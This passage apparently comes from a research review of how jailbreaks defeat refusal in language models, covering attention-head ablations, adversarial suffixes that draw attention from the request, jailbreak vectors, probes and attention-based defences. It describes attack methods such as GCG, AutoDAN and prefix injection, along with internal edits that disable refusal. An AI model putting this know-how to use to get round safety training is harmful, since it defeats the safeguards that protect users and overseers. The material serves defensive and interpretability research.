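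According to the paper's introduction, average safety under attack rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, although the paper's six individual results average 70.7%. But five of the six models also refused more harmless requests, which Chu and colleagues measured using 1,000 requests that look harmful but are not.

| Model | Safe replies under attack, original | Safe replies under attack, edited | Harmless requests refused, original | Harmless requests refused, edited |
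|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 77% | 98% | 38.8% | 45.3% |
| Llama-2 7B | 53% | 87% | 69.4% | 64.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 62% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| Guanaco 7B | 10% | 18% | 19.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30% | 70% | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 53% | 89% | 26.1% | 35.9% |

Chu and colleagues understate these increases by calling them marginal. Mistral's rate rose by 17 points, more than half its original value. Still, in every model, safety improved by more than needless refusals increased, so the edit did not simply make the models refuse everything more often. Scores on four standard benchmarks fell by an average of 1.7 points.

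The edit also helped against attacks written in fluent language. When another language model rewrote harmful requests until they succeeded, the edit raised Qwen3's share of safe replies from 48% to 94%. Guanaco's share rose only from 0% to 6%, perhaps because it had little refusal behaviour to strengthen.

Strengthening the heads more did not always increase safety. Amplifying Qwen3's detection heads more strongly, with the refusal heads' setting held fixed, reduced its safe replies from 94% to 59% and then to 2%. At the intermediate strength, its MMLU score had already fallen from 70.3% to 43.5%, so the edit was probably damaging the model as a whole.

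The results for Llama-3 don't fully fit the three-stage account. Strengthening only its detection heads raised the share of safe replies to prompts with adversarial suffixes from 72% to 97%, but the patching experiment had found that its refusal heads barely depended on those detection heads. The detection heads may act through components outside the selected set, or they may matter more when a suffix has weakened the usual signal.

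### Conflicting results from removing heads

*Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) found that zeroing attention heads barely reduced refusals, although a circuit of this kind should fail when enough of it is missing. The study ranked the heads of three models by how much of their attention fell on the system prompt, then zeroed up to 20 of them while the models answered 50 requests from HarmBench. Unedited, Mistral refused 39 requests, Llama-3 refused 49 and Gemma 2 refused all 50. With the heads zeroed, Mistral and Llama-3 each refused one fewer, and Gemma 2 still refused all 50.

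*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports a similar failure. Zeroing each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B, one at a time, never changed the refusal rate, and neither did zeroing all the attention in one middle layer. The edits did change the model's scores for the next token, so they were taking effect. Removing the first layer's attention ended the stock refusals, but the model then produced gibberish, such as "silly silly noble glorious", instead of harmful answers.

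Other edits to a few components had large effects.

| Study | Edit | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Flatten one head's attention, chosen per request | Llama-2 7B | Attack success 4% → 64% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Shrink the output of one to five heads, chosen per dataset | Llama-2 7B | Attack success −1 to +3 points |
| *Attention Is Where You Attack* | Zero up to 20 heads | Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B | At most one refusal lost per model |
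| *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* | Zero each head separately | Qwen2.5 1.5B | No refusals lost |
| Yin and colleagues | Push eight heads against refusal | Llama-3 8B | Attack success about 0% → 95.0% |
| Chu and colleagues | Zero the top 1% of circuit components, during a suffix attack | Llama-3 8B | Safe replies 75% → 2% |

These results don't strictly contradict each other, because no two studies made the same edit to the same heads under the same conditions.

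The papers' different rules for selecting heads could alone explain much of the disagreement. A head that attends to the system prompt may do so whatever the user asks, and *Attention Is Where You Attack* ranked heads without comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Models can also refuse without a system prompt, as Llama-2 did in Arditi and colleagues' tests. Zeroing the heads that attend to the system prompt could leave the route from the harmful word to the refusal intact. Chu and colleagues instead selected heads that attend to the harmful word.

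Even studies that look for the same thing disagree about how many heads matter, so the term "safety head" means something different in each. *First Token Matters* (2026) estimates the importance of connections between heads, then adds up each head's scores. It takes the top 200 heads in both Llama-3.1 8B (about a fifth of the total) and Qwen2.5 7B (about a quarter). Zhou and colleagues' largest effect came from a group of three heads.

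Zeroing a head can remove only its own contribution to the refusal signal, whereas reversing its output can also cancel contributions from other heads. Suppose ten heads each add 1 unit to the signal and the model refuses when the total exceeds 4. Zeroing four heads leaves a total of 6, so the model still refuses. Reversing those four instead gives 6 − 4 = 2, so the model answers.

Yin and colleagues made an edit of the second kind. They chose heads whose contribution to refusal falls during successful jailbreaks, then pushed the outputs of those heads against the refusal direction on ordinary harmful requests. Pushing eight heads gave attack success rates of 95.0% in Llama-3 8B and 81.6% in Llama-2 7B, compared with 4.0% and 10.2% for about 20 random heads. Disturbing the chosen heads can therefore stop refusal, but the result doesn't show that refusal depends on them. The random heads may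 also have received weaker pushes, because the size of the push depends on each head's weights.

Zhou and colleagues' flattened head fits the same pattern, because it still writes to the residual stream but writes the wrong content. *Attention Is Where You Attack* likewise found that misdirecting such heads can matter where removing them does not. A missing contribution may disrupt later layers less than a misleading one, though nobody has tested this with the two edits matched for size.

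Zeroing heads can still have an effect when refusal is already weak. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) zeroed one, two and three safety heads in Llama-2 7B. Attack success on AdvBench rose from 16.0% to 20.8%, 27.1% and 34.0% respectively, compared with 15.6% when random heads were zeroed. On another set of harmful requests, the model answered 58% before any heads were zeroed. Many of its refusals were probably so marginal that a small loss of signal could reverse them.

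The same applies to Chu and colleagues' removal test. In the example with ten heads, suppose an adversarial suffix has already reduced the total from 10 to 5. Zeroing two heads then leaves 3, and the model answers. Without the suffix, zeroing the same two heads would leave 8. Chu and colleagues conclude from Llama-3's collapse that the circuit is not redundant, but their test supports this only for a model under attack. They also zeroed neurons as well as heads, while *Attention Is Where You Attack* left every MLP layer intact.

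*Attention Is Where You Attack* attributes its null result to compensation by other heads and MLP layers, but it did not measure whether this occurs. Compensation means that other components contribute more after the edit than before. Redundancy requires only a surplus of signal, as in the ten-head example, where the model keeps refusing although no remaining head changes its output. Prakash and colleagues' dormant features, which become active when others are gone, are some evidence for compensation. Chu and colleagues' removal test is evidence against it for one group of components, because the refusal heads wrote less along the refusal direction once the detection heads were missing.

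Differences between models probably explain some of these results, but they can't explain all of them. Zhou and colleagues found their critical heads in Llama-2 and Vicuna, which share a base model, and neither is among the models with null results. Llama-3's results are harder to explain this way. It kept refusing without 20 of the heads that attend most to the system prompt, and it showed the weakest link between detection and refusal heads in the patching experiment. But it lost almost all its safety under attack when Chu and colleagues removed 1% of their circuit. The neurons in that 1% may be responsible, and zeroing them separately from the heads would show whether they are.

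Refusal may also be redundant across layers. An informal replication of the direction-removal experiment on Llama-3.1 8B, from July 2026, removed from each layer that layer's own refusal direction. Attacks succeeded 97% of the time with every layer edited and 98% with layer 12 skipped, even though layer 12's direction had the strongest effect when removed alone. However, the edits in layers 13 and above could have erased much of what layer 12 contributed, which weakens the evidence for redundancy.

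## How jailbreaks draw attention away from the request

An adversarial suffix leaves the harmful request intact in the prompt, yet the model answers it. Arditi and colleagues looked for the cause in the attention heads that write along the refusal direction. They tested one suffix that works on many requests in Qwen 1.8B, using 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses. They ran the model on each request alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length.

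Arditi and colleagues measured how strongly activations at the last post-instruction token aligned with the refusal direction. The alignment was strong for harmful requests with or without a random suffix, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to roughly the level of harmless requests. They then examined the eight attention heads that wrote most along the refusal direction when the requests had no suffix. With the adversarial suffix, these heads wrote far less along it, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix. Random suffixes did not have this effect, so the added length can't explain it.

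The size of such a loss is easy to calculate. Let $c_j$ be the amount that token $j$ would add along the refusal direction if a head gave it all of its attention. With attention weights $A_j$, the head writes

$$w = \sum_j A_j\, c_j$$

Suppose each token of the request contributes 5 and all other tokens contribute 0. A head that gives 0.8 of its attention to the request writes 0.8 × 5 = 4.0. If a suffix reduces that share to 0.2, the head writes 1.0, although the request hasn't changed. If the suffix tokens also contribute −1 each and receive the other 0.8, the head writes 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. A suffix can therefore weaken the refusal signal by taking attention from the request, by adding content that counts against refusal, or both.

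Arditi and colleagues observed the shift in attention but didn't reverse it to see whether refusals returned. They also studied only one suffix on one small model, and they don't claim to fully explain how suffixes work.

### Blocking attention to the suffix

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested the link by intervening on it. They used GCG, a popular search program for adversarial suffixes, to produce about 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, and combined these with 741 harmful requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts. They repeated some of the analysis on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama-3.1 8B. A classifier graded each reply from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.65 or more as a successful attack and 0.35 or less as a failure.

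The attention knockout experiment used 1,000 successful attacks and blocked one later group of tokens at a time from attending to the suffix, in every layer. Nearly all the attacks failed when the post-instruction tokens couldn't attend to the suffix, but attacks failed only occasionally when the opening words of the reply couldn't.

GCG searches for suffixes that make a model begin its reply by agreeing, so a suffix might work only by producing that opening. To check, Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied an agreeing opening themselves and repeated the knockout. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed. The suffix's effect on the post-instruction tokens must therefore go beyond producing the first words of the reply.

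Knocking out attention to the suffix doesn't establish why the attack fails. Each head's attention weights sum to one, so the weight that would have gone to the suffix goes to the remaining tokens, including the request. The attack might fail because the suffix's content is missing or because the request has regained attention.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to turn failed attacks into successful ones. They made 300 pairs of prompts in which both prompts had the same request but only one had a suffix that worked. They used activation patching to copy the attention layers' output at the post-instruction tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though the prompt text was unchanged. Patching the first few tokens of the reply as well raised the success rate slightly, which fits other evidence that safety training acts mainly on those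 tokens.

The experiment shows that the post-instruction tokens carry most of the attack's effect. It cannot show how much of that effect comes from the suffix's own content, because the patched output combines what the heads copied from the suffix with what they copied from the request.

### How much of the output comes from the suffix

A head can attend strongly to a token and copy very little from it, so Ben-Tov and colleagues measure what the heads write instead of relying on attention weights. Let $y_i$ be the vector that all the heads in a layer together copy from token $i$ to the last post-instruction token, and let $y$ be the sum of these vectors over all tokens. The dominance score of a group of tokens $T$ is

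$$D_T = \frac{\big(\sum_{i \in T} y_i\big)\cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

Suppose the heads copy (3, 1) from the suffix, (0, 1) from the request and (1, 0) from the template. The total is (4, 2), whose squared length is 20. Each group's score is its dot product with the total, divided by 20, so the suffix scores (3 × 4 + 1 × 2)/20 = 0.7, the request 0.1 and the template 0.2. The scores always sum to one, but a group has a negative score if its vector points against the total.

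In Gemma, the score of a request about building a bomb faded from about layer 7, and a GCG suffix, unlike a random one, dominated after layer 15. Ben-Tov and colleagues then used 30 harmful requests to compare GCG suffixes with five other kinds of added text: random characters or words, irrelevant facts, instructions about style, insistent demands for a harmless opening such as a greeting, and handwritten jailbreak instructions that demand agreement.

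The GCG suffixes had dominance scores more than 1.5 times as high as the other kinds of suffix, averaged over the upper half of the layers. Length and an insistent tone therefore cannot fully explain the GCG scores. The difference also limits how far the result extends, because if the handwritten instructions can jailbreak a model, they must do so with much less dominance than a GCG suffix has.

A high score means that most of a layer's output comes from the suffix, but that output may have little to do with refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues do not establish which directions the suffixes strengthen or what the MLPs contribute.

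### Suffixes that work on many requests

Each suffix came from a search against a single request, but most worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the share of requests a suffix works on its universality. For 350 suffixes, they compared universality with the suffix's average dominance score across a set of harmful requests.

The rank correlation was strongest in the later middle layers. It reached 0.55 at layer 20 in Gemma, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62, and 0.62 at layer 21 in Qwen2.5. The first and last layers showed no such relationship. The most universal suffixes all had unusually high dominance, but a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank. The interval may also be too narrow, because the pool included suffixes from intermediate steps of the same searches, and these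 aren't independent.

Dominance might result from the model's compliance rather than cause it. To test this, Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the comparison using only attempts the model had refused, and the relationship remained. Suffixes that work on many requests therefore dominate the last post-instruction token even when they fail.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, approached universality through the refusal direction. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, then tried every suffix on 99 requests for which it had not been made. This extends the single-suffix analysis of Arditi and colleagues to 990,000 combinations per model. For each combination, they measured how far the suffix pushed the activation back along the refusal direction $r$:

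$$\text{push} = a_{\text{request}}\cdot r \;-\; a_{\text{request + suffix}}\cdot r$$

They also measured how strongly the request aligned with the refusal direction before they added the suffix, and how far the suffix moved the activation at right angles to that direction. A regression combined these two measures with push. With the other two at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 3 in Llama-3.2 1B and by 21 to 37 in the other models. Push was the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna, where the request's initial alignment mattered more. Movement at right angles had a smaller effect, positive in two models and negative in two.

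A suffix made for one request worked only slightly more often on requests with a similar meaning than on less similar ones. Some suffixes even failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

These are correlations, and the correlation with push is partly to be expected. A model whose activation is far back along the refusal direction is nearly always about to comply, so the result reveals little about how the suffix moved the activation there. The suffix could plausibly do so by dominating the post-instruction tokens. But the two studies used different suffixes and mostly different models, so it is still unknown whether the suffixes with the highest dominance also push hardest.

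### Attention slipping in other attacks

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, asked whether attacks other than suffixes cause the same loss. They tested GCG, AutoDAN (which rewrites the text around a request) and a many-shot attack with eight invented exchanges, on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their measure, the attention rate, compares how much attention a head gives to the harmful request with and without the surrounding attack:

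$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\text{attention to the request within the attack}}{\text{attention to the request alone}}$$

A head that gives 0.5 of its attention to the request alone and 0.15 within the attack has a rate of 0.3.

In Gemma 2 9B, the median rate across all heads was about 0.8 at the start of the GCG search, when the suffix was not yet effective, and about 0.3 at the end. Adding the ineffective suffix therefore reduced attention to the request by about a fifth at the median, and the search reduced it much further. The rate also fell sharply in the other three models.

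AutoDAN and many-shot attacks don't progress as clearly from failure to success, so Hu and colleagues started with finished attack prompts and replaced different proportions of the text around the request with a meaningless placeholder. The more of the original text they kept, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. This held for all three kinds of attack.

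Each placeholder replaced an existing token, so length alone can't explain the trend. But ordinary meaningful text might also attract more attention than a row of placeholders. A comparison with harmless text of the same length and style would show how much of the loss is specific to jailbreaks. Ben-Tov and colleagues made such a comparison, but only for short suffixes.

*Attention Slipping* describes a broad fall across heads, whereas *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports a more limited change. It compared average attention maps for harmless and jailbreak prompts in three instruction-tuned models and found consistent differences only in certain parts of the maps. This evidence comes from comparing heatmaps by eye. The heatmaps cover attention between all tokens, so the request could lose much of its share of attention while most of the map stayed the same.

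### Defences that change attention

If lost attention causes jailbreaks, restoring it should prevent them. Hu and colleagues first examined two existing defences, SmoothLLM and Token Highlighter. SmoothLLM makes random changes to several copies of a prompt and combines the model's replies, while Token Highlighter shrinks the embeddings of tokens that seem important to a jailbreak. Stronger settings of either defence lowered attack success and raised the attention rate.

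The proposed Attention Sharpening method divides the attention scores for the prompt's tokens by a temperature $T$ below 1 before the softmax. This increases the differences between the attention weights but keeps the total attention to the prompt the same.

Sharpening always raises the weight of the token with the highest score, but a token with a lower score can lose weight. In the four-token example from the start, the harmful word A scored 2, the others scored 1 and 0, and the added token D scored 3. Halving the temperature doubles every score. The next table shows how this changes A's weight, and how it would if D had scored only 1.

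| Score of added token D | Weight of A, normal | Weight of A, sharpened (T = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.237 | 0.117 |
| 1 | 0.534 | 0.776 |

When D scores 3, sharpening takes even more attention from the harmful word. Hu and colleagues anticipate this case and suggest that the model may then fail to give a harmful answer because it misses what is being requested. A drop in attack success could therefore mean either that the model has recognised the request again or that it can no longer interpret it.

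The attack prompts used to test the defences had all succeeded against the undefended models. The win rate is the share of harmless requests for which a judge model preferred the tested model's reply to an older model's. The figures are averages over the four models.

| Defence | Attack success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% |
| Attention Sharpening | 51% | 80.7% |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% |
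| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% |

Sharpening stopped about half the attacks and slightly reduced the quality of replies. With sharpening, attack success ranged from 28% in Gemma 2 to 75% in Mistral. SmoothLLM scored worst on quality, but it also blocked many more attacks, so the win rates aren't directly comparable. Hu and colleagues also ran new GCG searches against the sharpened models, which is a harder test than reusing old prompts. Average attack success fell from 42% without the defence to 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2, though the lower temperature also reduced the quality of ordinary replies.

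Ben-Tov and colleagues built a defence that weakens some of what attention heads copy from the user's text to the post-instruction tokens. It shrinks the 1% of these contributions with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. It needs no training and can be applied without identifying which part of the prompt is a suffix.

| Model | Attack success | MMLU score | Win rate on harmless requests |
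|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 56.7% → 55.7% | 65.6% → 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 57.5% → 56.9% | 35.2% → 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% |

Before the defence is applied, attack success is 60% in every model because the researchers chose a mix of prompts in which 60% worked. The defence cut that rate by more than half in each model. However, the suffixes came from searches against the unedited models, and an attacker who searched against the defended model might do better.

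The two attention defences make nearly opposite edits. Sharpening enlarges the largest attention weights, while Ben-Tov and colleagues shrink the largest contributions, yet both reduce attack success. One explanation is that optimised suffixes are fragile, so many kinds of disturbance break them. SmoothLLM supports this, since it also reduces attack success by changing the text at random. A defence that works is therefore weak evidence that the attack succeeded by drawing attention away from the request, unless random edits of the same size reduce attack success much less.

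A model can also resist jailbreaks without direct changes to its attention weights. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) selects a share of the heads and multiplies each one's output by a single positive factor, which changes the output's size but not its direction. In one experiment, scaling 20% of the heads blocked 98.1% of attacks on average and still let 97.2% of harmless requests through. Scaling only 1% of the heads blocked 81.7% of attacks. Strengthening or weakening head outputs can apparently make up for much of what an attack takes away, at least when many heads are scaled.

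### Attention weight and influence

When an attack succeeds, the model usually still writes about the subject of the request, so information about the request must reach the reply. Tokens in the reply can attend to the request directly. They may also get some of this information by attending to the suffix in later layers, because suffix tokens come after the request and can attend to it in earlier layers. Neither the attention rate nor the dominance score distinguishes this information from the suffix's own content.

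Yin and colleagues came closer to measuring what each part of the prompt contributes to refusal. They used several kinds of successful attack, including suffixes, rewritten prompts and many-shot prompts. Few attempts succeeded, so of roughly 10,000 they could use only 378 against Llama-2 7B and 176 against Llama-3 8B. For each head, they split its contribution to the refusal signal between the tokens of the original request and the tokens the attack added. To do this, they multiplied each token's attention weight by what the head would copy from that token along the refusal direction, measured against the head's average on harmless prompts.

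In the heads that jailbreaks suppress, the added tokens contributed about −1.5 standard deviations. If the attack had only drawn attention to neutral text, their contribution would have been near zero, the level of a harmless prompt. The added tokens therefore do more than draw attention away from the request, like the suffix in the arithmetic example whose tokens contributed −1.

In a second group of heads, the same added tokens contributed about +1.5 standard deviations, while the request's own tokens contributed about as much as in the suppressed heads. Yin and colleagues had sorted the heads by whether their signal fell or rose under attack, so some difference between the groups was inevitable, but they also found that it came from the attack's tokens instead of the request's. The same text can weaken the harm-related signal in some heads and strengthen it in others, even when the model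 complies.

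## What jailbreaks change in the residual stream, and what they leave

The best-known explanation that covers other jailbreaks as well as adversarial suffixes comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, and concerns training instead of internals. They trace jailbreaks to competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Objectives compete because developers train a model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and an attack can use one aim against the other. In prefix injection, for example, the attacker tells the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. Generalisation is mismatched when safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining did, so a model can understand a translated or encoded request without having learned to refuse it. *A Domain-Based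 Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this account a prominent hypothesis and adds that why safeguards fail under particular attacks is still not well understood.

Whether a jailbreak exploits competing objectives or puts a request in an unfamiliar form, the model might represent the request as harmful and answer it anyway, or the attack might keep it from representing the harm at all. Researchers therefore study activations to find out whether a jailbreak stops the model from recognising harm or only stops it from refusing.

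A jailbreak suffix doesn't change the activations at the request's own tokens, because the attention mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones. Any harm signal at those tokens therefore remains, and the suffix can change only the information that later positions gather. Text before the request, such as a persona or a series of invented exchanges, can change the activations at both the request's tokens and later positions.

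### A shift that many jailbreaks share

Zou and colleagues had found that Vicuna still separated harmful from harmless instructions under two kinds of jailbreak. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked more widely, with 26 kinds of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and seven models. They summarised the effect of each kind $j$ as a jailbreak vector, the average change in activation when they added the jailbreak to a request $q$:

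$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D}\Big(x(q \text{ with jailbreak } j) - x(q)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at the last token of the instruction, usually in a middle layer, and $D$ is a set of 282 requests. In the four models easiest to jailbreak, all the vectors from effective jailbreaks pointed in partly similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. A vector from translation into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak, was much less similar to the others.

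Ball and colleagues then reran attacks that had succeeded, this time subtracting a jailbreak vector while the model ran. Some of these vectors came from other kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded. For the middle column, they first removed each vector's component along a harmfulness direction.

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Without harmfulness component | Random vector |
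|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |

Subtracting the vector of one jailbreak nearly always stopped the others. Even the vector from gibberish GCG suffixes blocked attacks in readable English. The edit also lowered MMLU scores by up to 2.8 points in Vicuna and MPT and by 16 points in Qwen.

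Without the harmfulness component, the vectors lost about 70% of their advantage over random vectors in Llama 2 and both Vicuna models, about half in Qwen, and almost none in MPT. Successful jailbreaks also lowered the activations' similarity to the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction in most models, with the largest drop in Vicuna 13B and a much smaller one in MPT. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing harmfulness is a central mechanism, though not the only one.

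The size of the drop in the harmfulness signal didn't predict how often a jailbreak worked. Requests for a poem produced one of the largest drops but succeeded only 33% of the time in Vicuna 13B. A persona attack barely lowered the signal in Qwen, yet succeeded 96% of the time. Ball and colleagues suggest that in cases like the persona attack, the model may detect the harm but fail to trigger a refusal, or its tendency to follow instructions may override refusal.

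The transfer between jailbreaks is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than it looks. Each vector compares a request that the model usually refuses with a version that it often answers, so the vector includes the difference between refusing and complying, whatever made the model comply. Two attacks could work in unrelated ways and their vectors would still share that component. The Italian control doesn't rule out this possibility, because translation into Italian changed the wording without making the model comply.

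It is similarly unclear whether the harmfulness direction represents only harmfulness. Ball and colleagues measured it at the end of the instruction, and they acknowledge that activations there may already encode the decision to refuse. When they averaged over all the prompt's tokens instead, the drop in harmfulness was smaller in every model except MPT. Part of the drop they measured at the end of the instruction may therefore reflect reduced refusal.

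### Refusal and agreement during the reply

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, tracked refusal and agreement separately across seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models. They searched each model for the attention heads that contribute most to words such as "Sorry" or "Sure". In Llama-2 7B, the strongest refusal head was in layer 21 and the strongest agreement head was in layer 26. The table gives each head's average output, scaled so that the refusal head scores 1 on plain harmful requests and the agreement head scores 1 on harmless ones.

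| Prompt given to Llama-2 7B | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| GCG (adversarial suffix) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR (rewriting by another model) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM (rewriting inside another task) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon (code completion) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
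| AutoDAN (evolved text around the request) | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| GPTFuzz (altered handwritten templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 |

In He et al.'s tests on Llama-2 7B, only the fiction, rewriting and code attacks clearly both weakened the refusal head's activity and strengthened the agreement head's. GCG and PAIR strengthened the agreement head but left the refusal head fully active, while AutoDAN and GPTFuzz weakened the refusal head and hardly changed the agreement head. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that every attack suppresses the refusal signal and strengthens the agreement signal. The effects also vary by model, and in Vicuna 7B, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon left the refusal head at full strength.

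Arditi and colleagues measured eight heads and saw them write much less along the refusal direction when they added a suffix. In another model, He and colleagues measured a single late refusal head by its effect on particular words, and it stayed fully active under GCG. Both results could be true, because a suffix could weaken most of the refusal signal without affecting one such head.

To measure whether models represent requests as harmful, He and colleagues trained probes on AdvBench requests and harmless rewrites of them. In Llama-2 7B, the probes classified DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon prompts as safe in every layer, but classified AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful in the last layers. The first three attacks turn a request into a story, a form to fill in or a piece of code, and the probes' training data contained nothing similar. Their classifications may therefore reflect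 the format as well as how the model represents the request. The probes also classified most attacks as safe in roughly the first ten layers, but this is weaker evidence because they only became highly accurate at around layer 10.

Attacks that changed the two heads more also scored as safer on the probes, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. Some correlation is expected, because He and colleagues used the probes' safety direction to choose the words they identified the heads with.

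Some prompts made a model refuse first and then answer. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strongly active while Llama-2 wrote its opening apology. The signal then faded, and the model gave the harmful instructions. For a given change in the two heads, these prompts scored as more harmful on the probes than prompts that the model answered at once. The model evidently detected enough harm to begin a refusal but not enough to maintain it. A metric based only on the first word of the reply would count such an attack as a failure.

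### Predictors that fail on new attacks

If all jailbreaks worked the same way, a probe trained to detect success on some attacks should also detect it on others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 10,800 attempts built from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They trained probes on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt to predict whether each attempt would succeed. On new prompts from attack methods used in training, accuracy exceeded 80% in three of the five models and was at least 70% in the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

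Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on the ten most successful attacks, leaving out one at a time. On the attack left out, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The researchers infer that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. Those features affect behaviour, since harmful answers nearly doubled when the researchers used non-linear probes to push activations towards predicted success. Pushing the other way reduced harmful answers about as much as safety fine-tuning did.

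This result and the transfer of jailbreak vectors can both be right, because attacks can have the same effect on refusal through different features. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal exceeds 2, and a plain harmful request produces a signal of 4. Attack A succeeds when it lowers the signal to 1, and its successful prompts happen to contain much more fictional framing than its failed ones. A probe trained on A may learn to predict success from the framing. If attack B's successful prompts contain less framing than its failed ones, the probe will do worse than guessing on B. But subtracting A's average shift still raises B's refusal signal from 1 to 4, and the model refuses.

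The probes may also have failed to transfer because there were few successful attacks to train them on. Attacks rarely succeeded on most of the models. Even the best attack on Llama-3.2 3B worked on only 14% of requests, or about 42 of 300. Probes transferred well in only one model, a Mistral model on which the best attack worked more than 90% of the time. Kirch and colleagues point out that this model had no safety fine-tuning, but there were also far more successful attacks on it to train the probes on.

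### Heads that stay active under attack

The main evidence that a harm signal persists comes from Yin and colleagues, who examined individual attention heads. They paired each successful attack with the plain version of the same request, which the model had refused.

For each head in the first 13 or 15 layers, they compared how much it wrote along the refusal direction on harmless, harmful and attacked prompts. They used the overlap coefficient, the area two distributions share, which ranges from 0 (fully separate) to 1 (identical). A head counted as sensitive to harm if its outputs on harmful and harmless prompts overlapped by less than 0.5. They then classified these heads by comparing their outputs on plain harmful requests and successful attacks, using the same threshold.

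| Effect of a successful attack on the head's output | Heads in Llama-3 8B | Heads in Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes little | 80 | 43 |
| Falls | 21 | 20 |
| Rises | 17 | 19 |

More than 60% of the heads whose output fell were in layers 0 to 3, while those whose output rose were mostly in layers 5 to 12. The largest group of heads changed little, which is good evidence against a complete loss of the signal. But the threshold allows a head to shift noticeably and still count as stable, because two bell curves of equal width overlap by half when their averages are about 1.35 standard deviations apart.

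The suppressed heads are the ones that Yin and colleagues pushed against refusal in the earlier experiment, where pushing eight of them was enough to jailbreak both models. Yin and colleagues don't claim that real attacks work only this way.

Successful attacks weakened the refusal signal but did not remove it. In Llama-2, the average size of the mid-layer heads' output along the refusal direction was 0.397 on plain harmful requests and 0.222 during successful attacks, a drop of 44%. In Llama-3, it fell from 0.0086 to 0.0062, or 28%.

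Even these figures may overstate what remained, because the average ignores signs, so heads that push against refusal raise it as much as heads that push towards it. Suppose four heads write 3, 3, 2 and 2 units towards refusal on a plain request, and 3, 2, −2 and −1 under attack. The average size of their contributions falls only from 2.5 to 2, but the total falls from 10 to 2.

It is also unclear what the rising heads respond to. Their strong activity under attack came from the attack's own text, so they may have detected attempted manipulation, or just an odd prompt, rather than continuing to represent the harm in the request. Putting harmless requests inside the same attack text would help distinguish these possibilities. If the heads became just as active, they would be responding to the attack text.

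When Yin and colleagues suppressed these heads during attacks, mid-layer activity fell by a further 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3. Other components must therefore sustain most of the surviving activity. The study did not examine MLP layers.

### Reading the surviving signal

Yin and colleagues also built a detector that labels a prompt as harmful from a model's internal activity. It selects the places where that activity differs most between harmful and harmless prompts, adds up the strongest signals there and compares the total with a threshold. It requires no training and draws on many more components than the two groups of heads that attacks shift. They compared it with WildGuard, a model trained to spot harmful text, on ten collections of prompts. Scores are macro-F1, which penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

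Averaged across the collections, the detector scored 0.888 when applied to Llama-3 8B, and WildGuard scored 0.880. However, WildGuard beat the Llama-3 detector on all three collections of adversarial prompts, by 0.006 to 0.035. The detector made up for this on other collections, notably ordinary toxic conversations. When applied to Llama-2 7B, the detector averaged only 0.752, and on two of the three adversarial collections it did slightly worse than using the model's own refusals as the verdict.

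Weaker models provide better evidence of persistence, because attacks get past their refusals more often.

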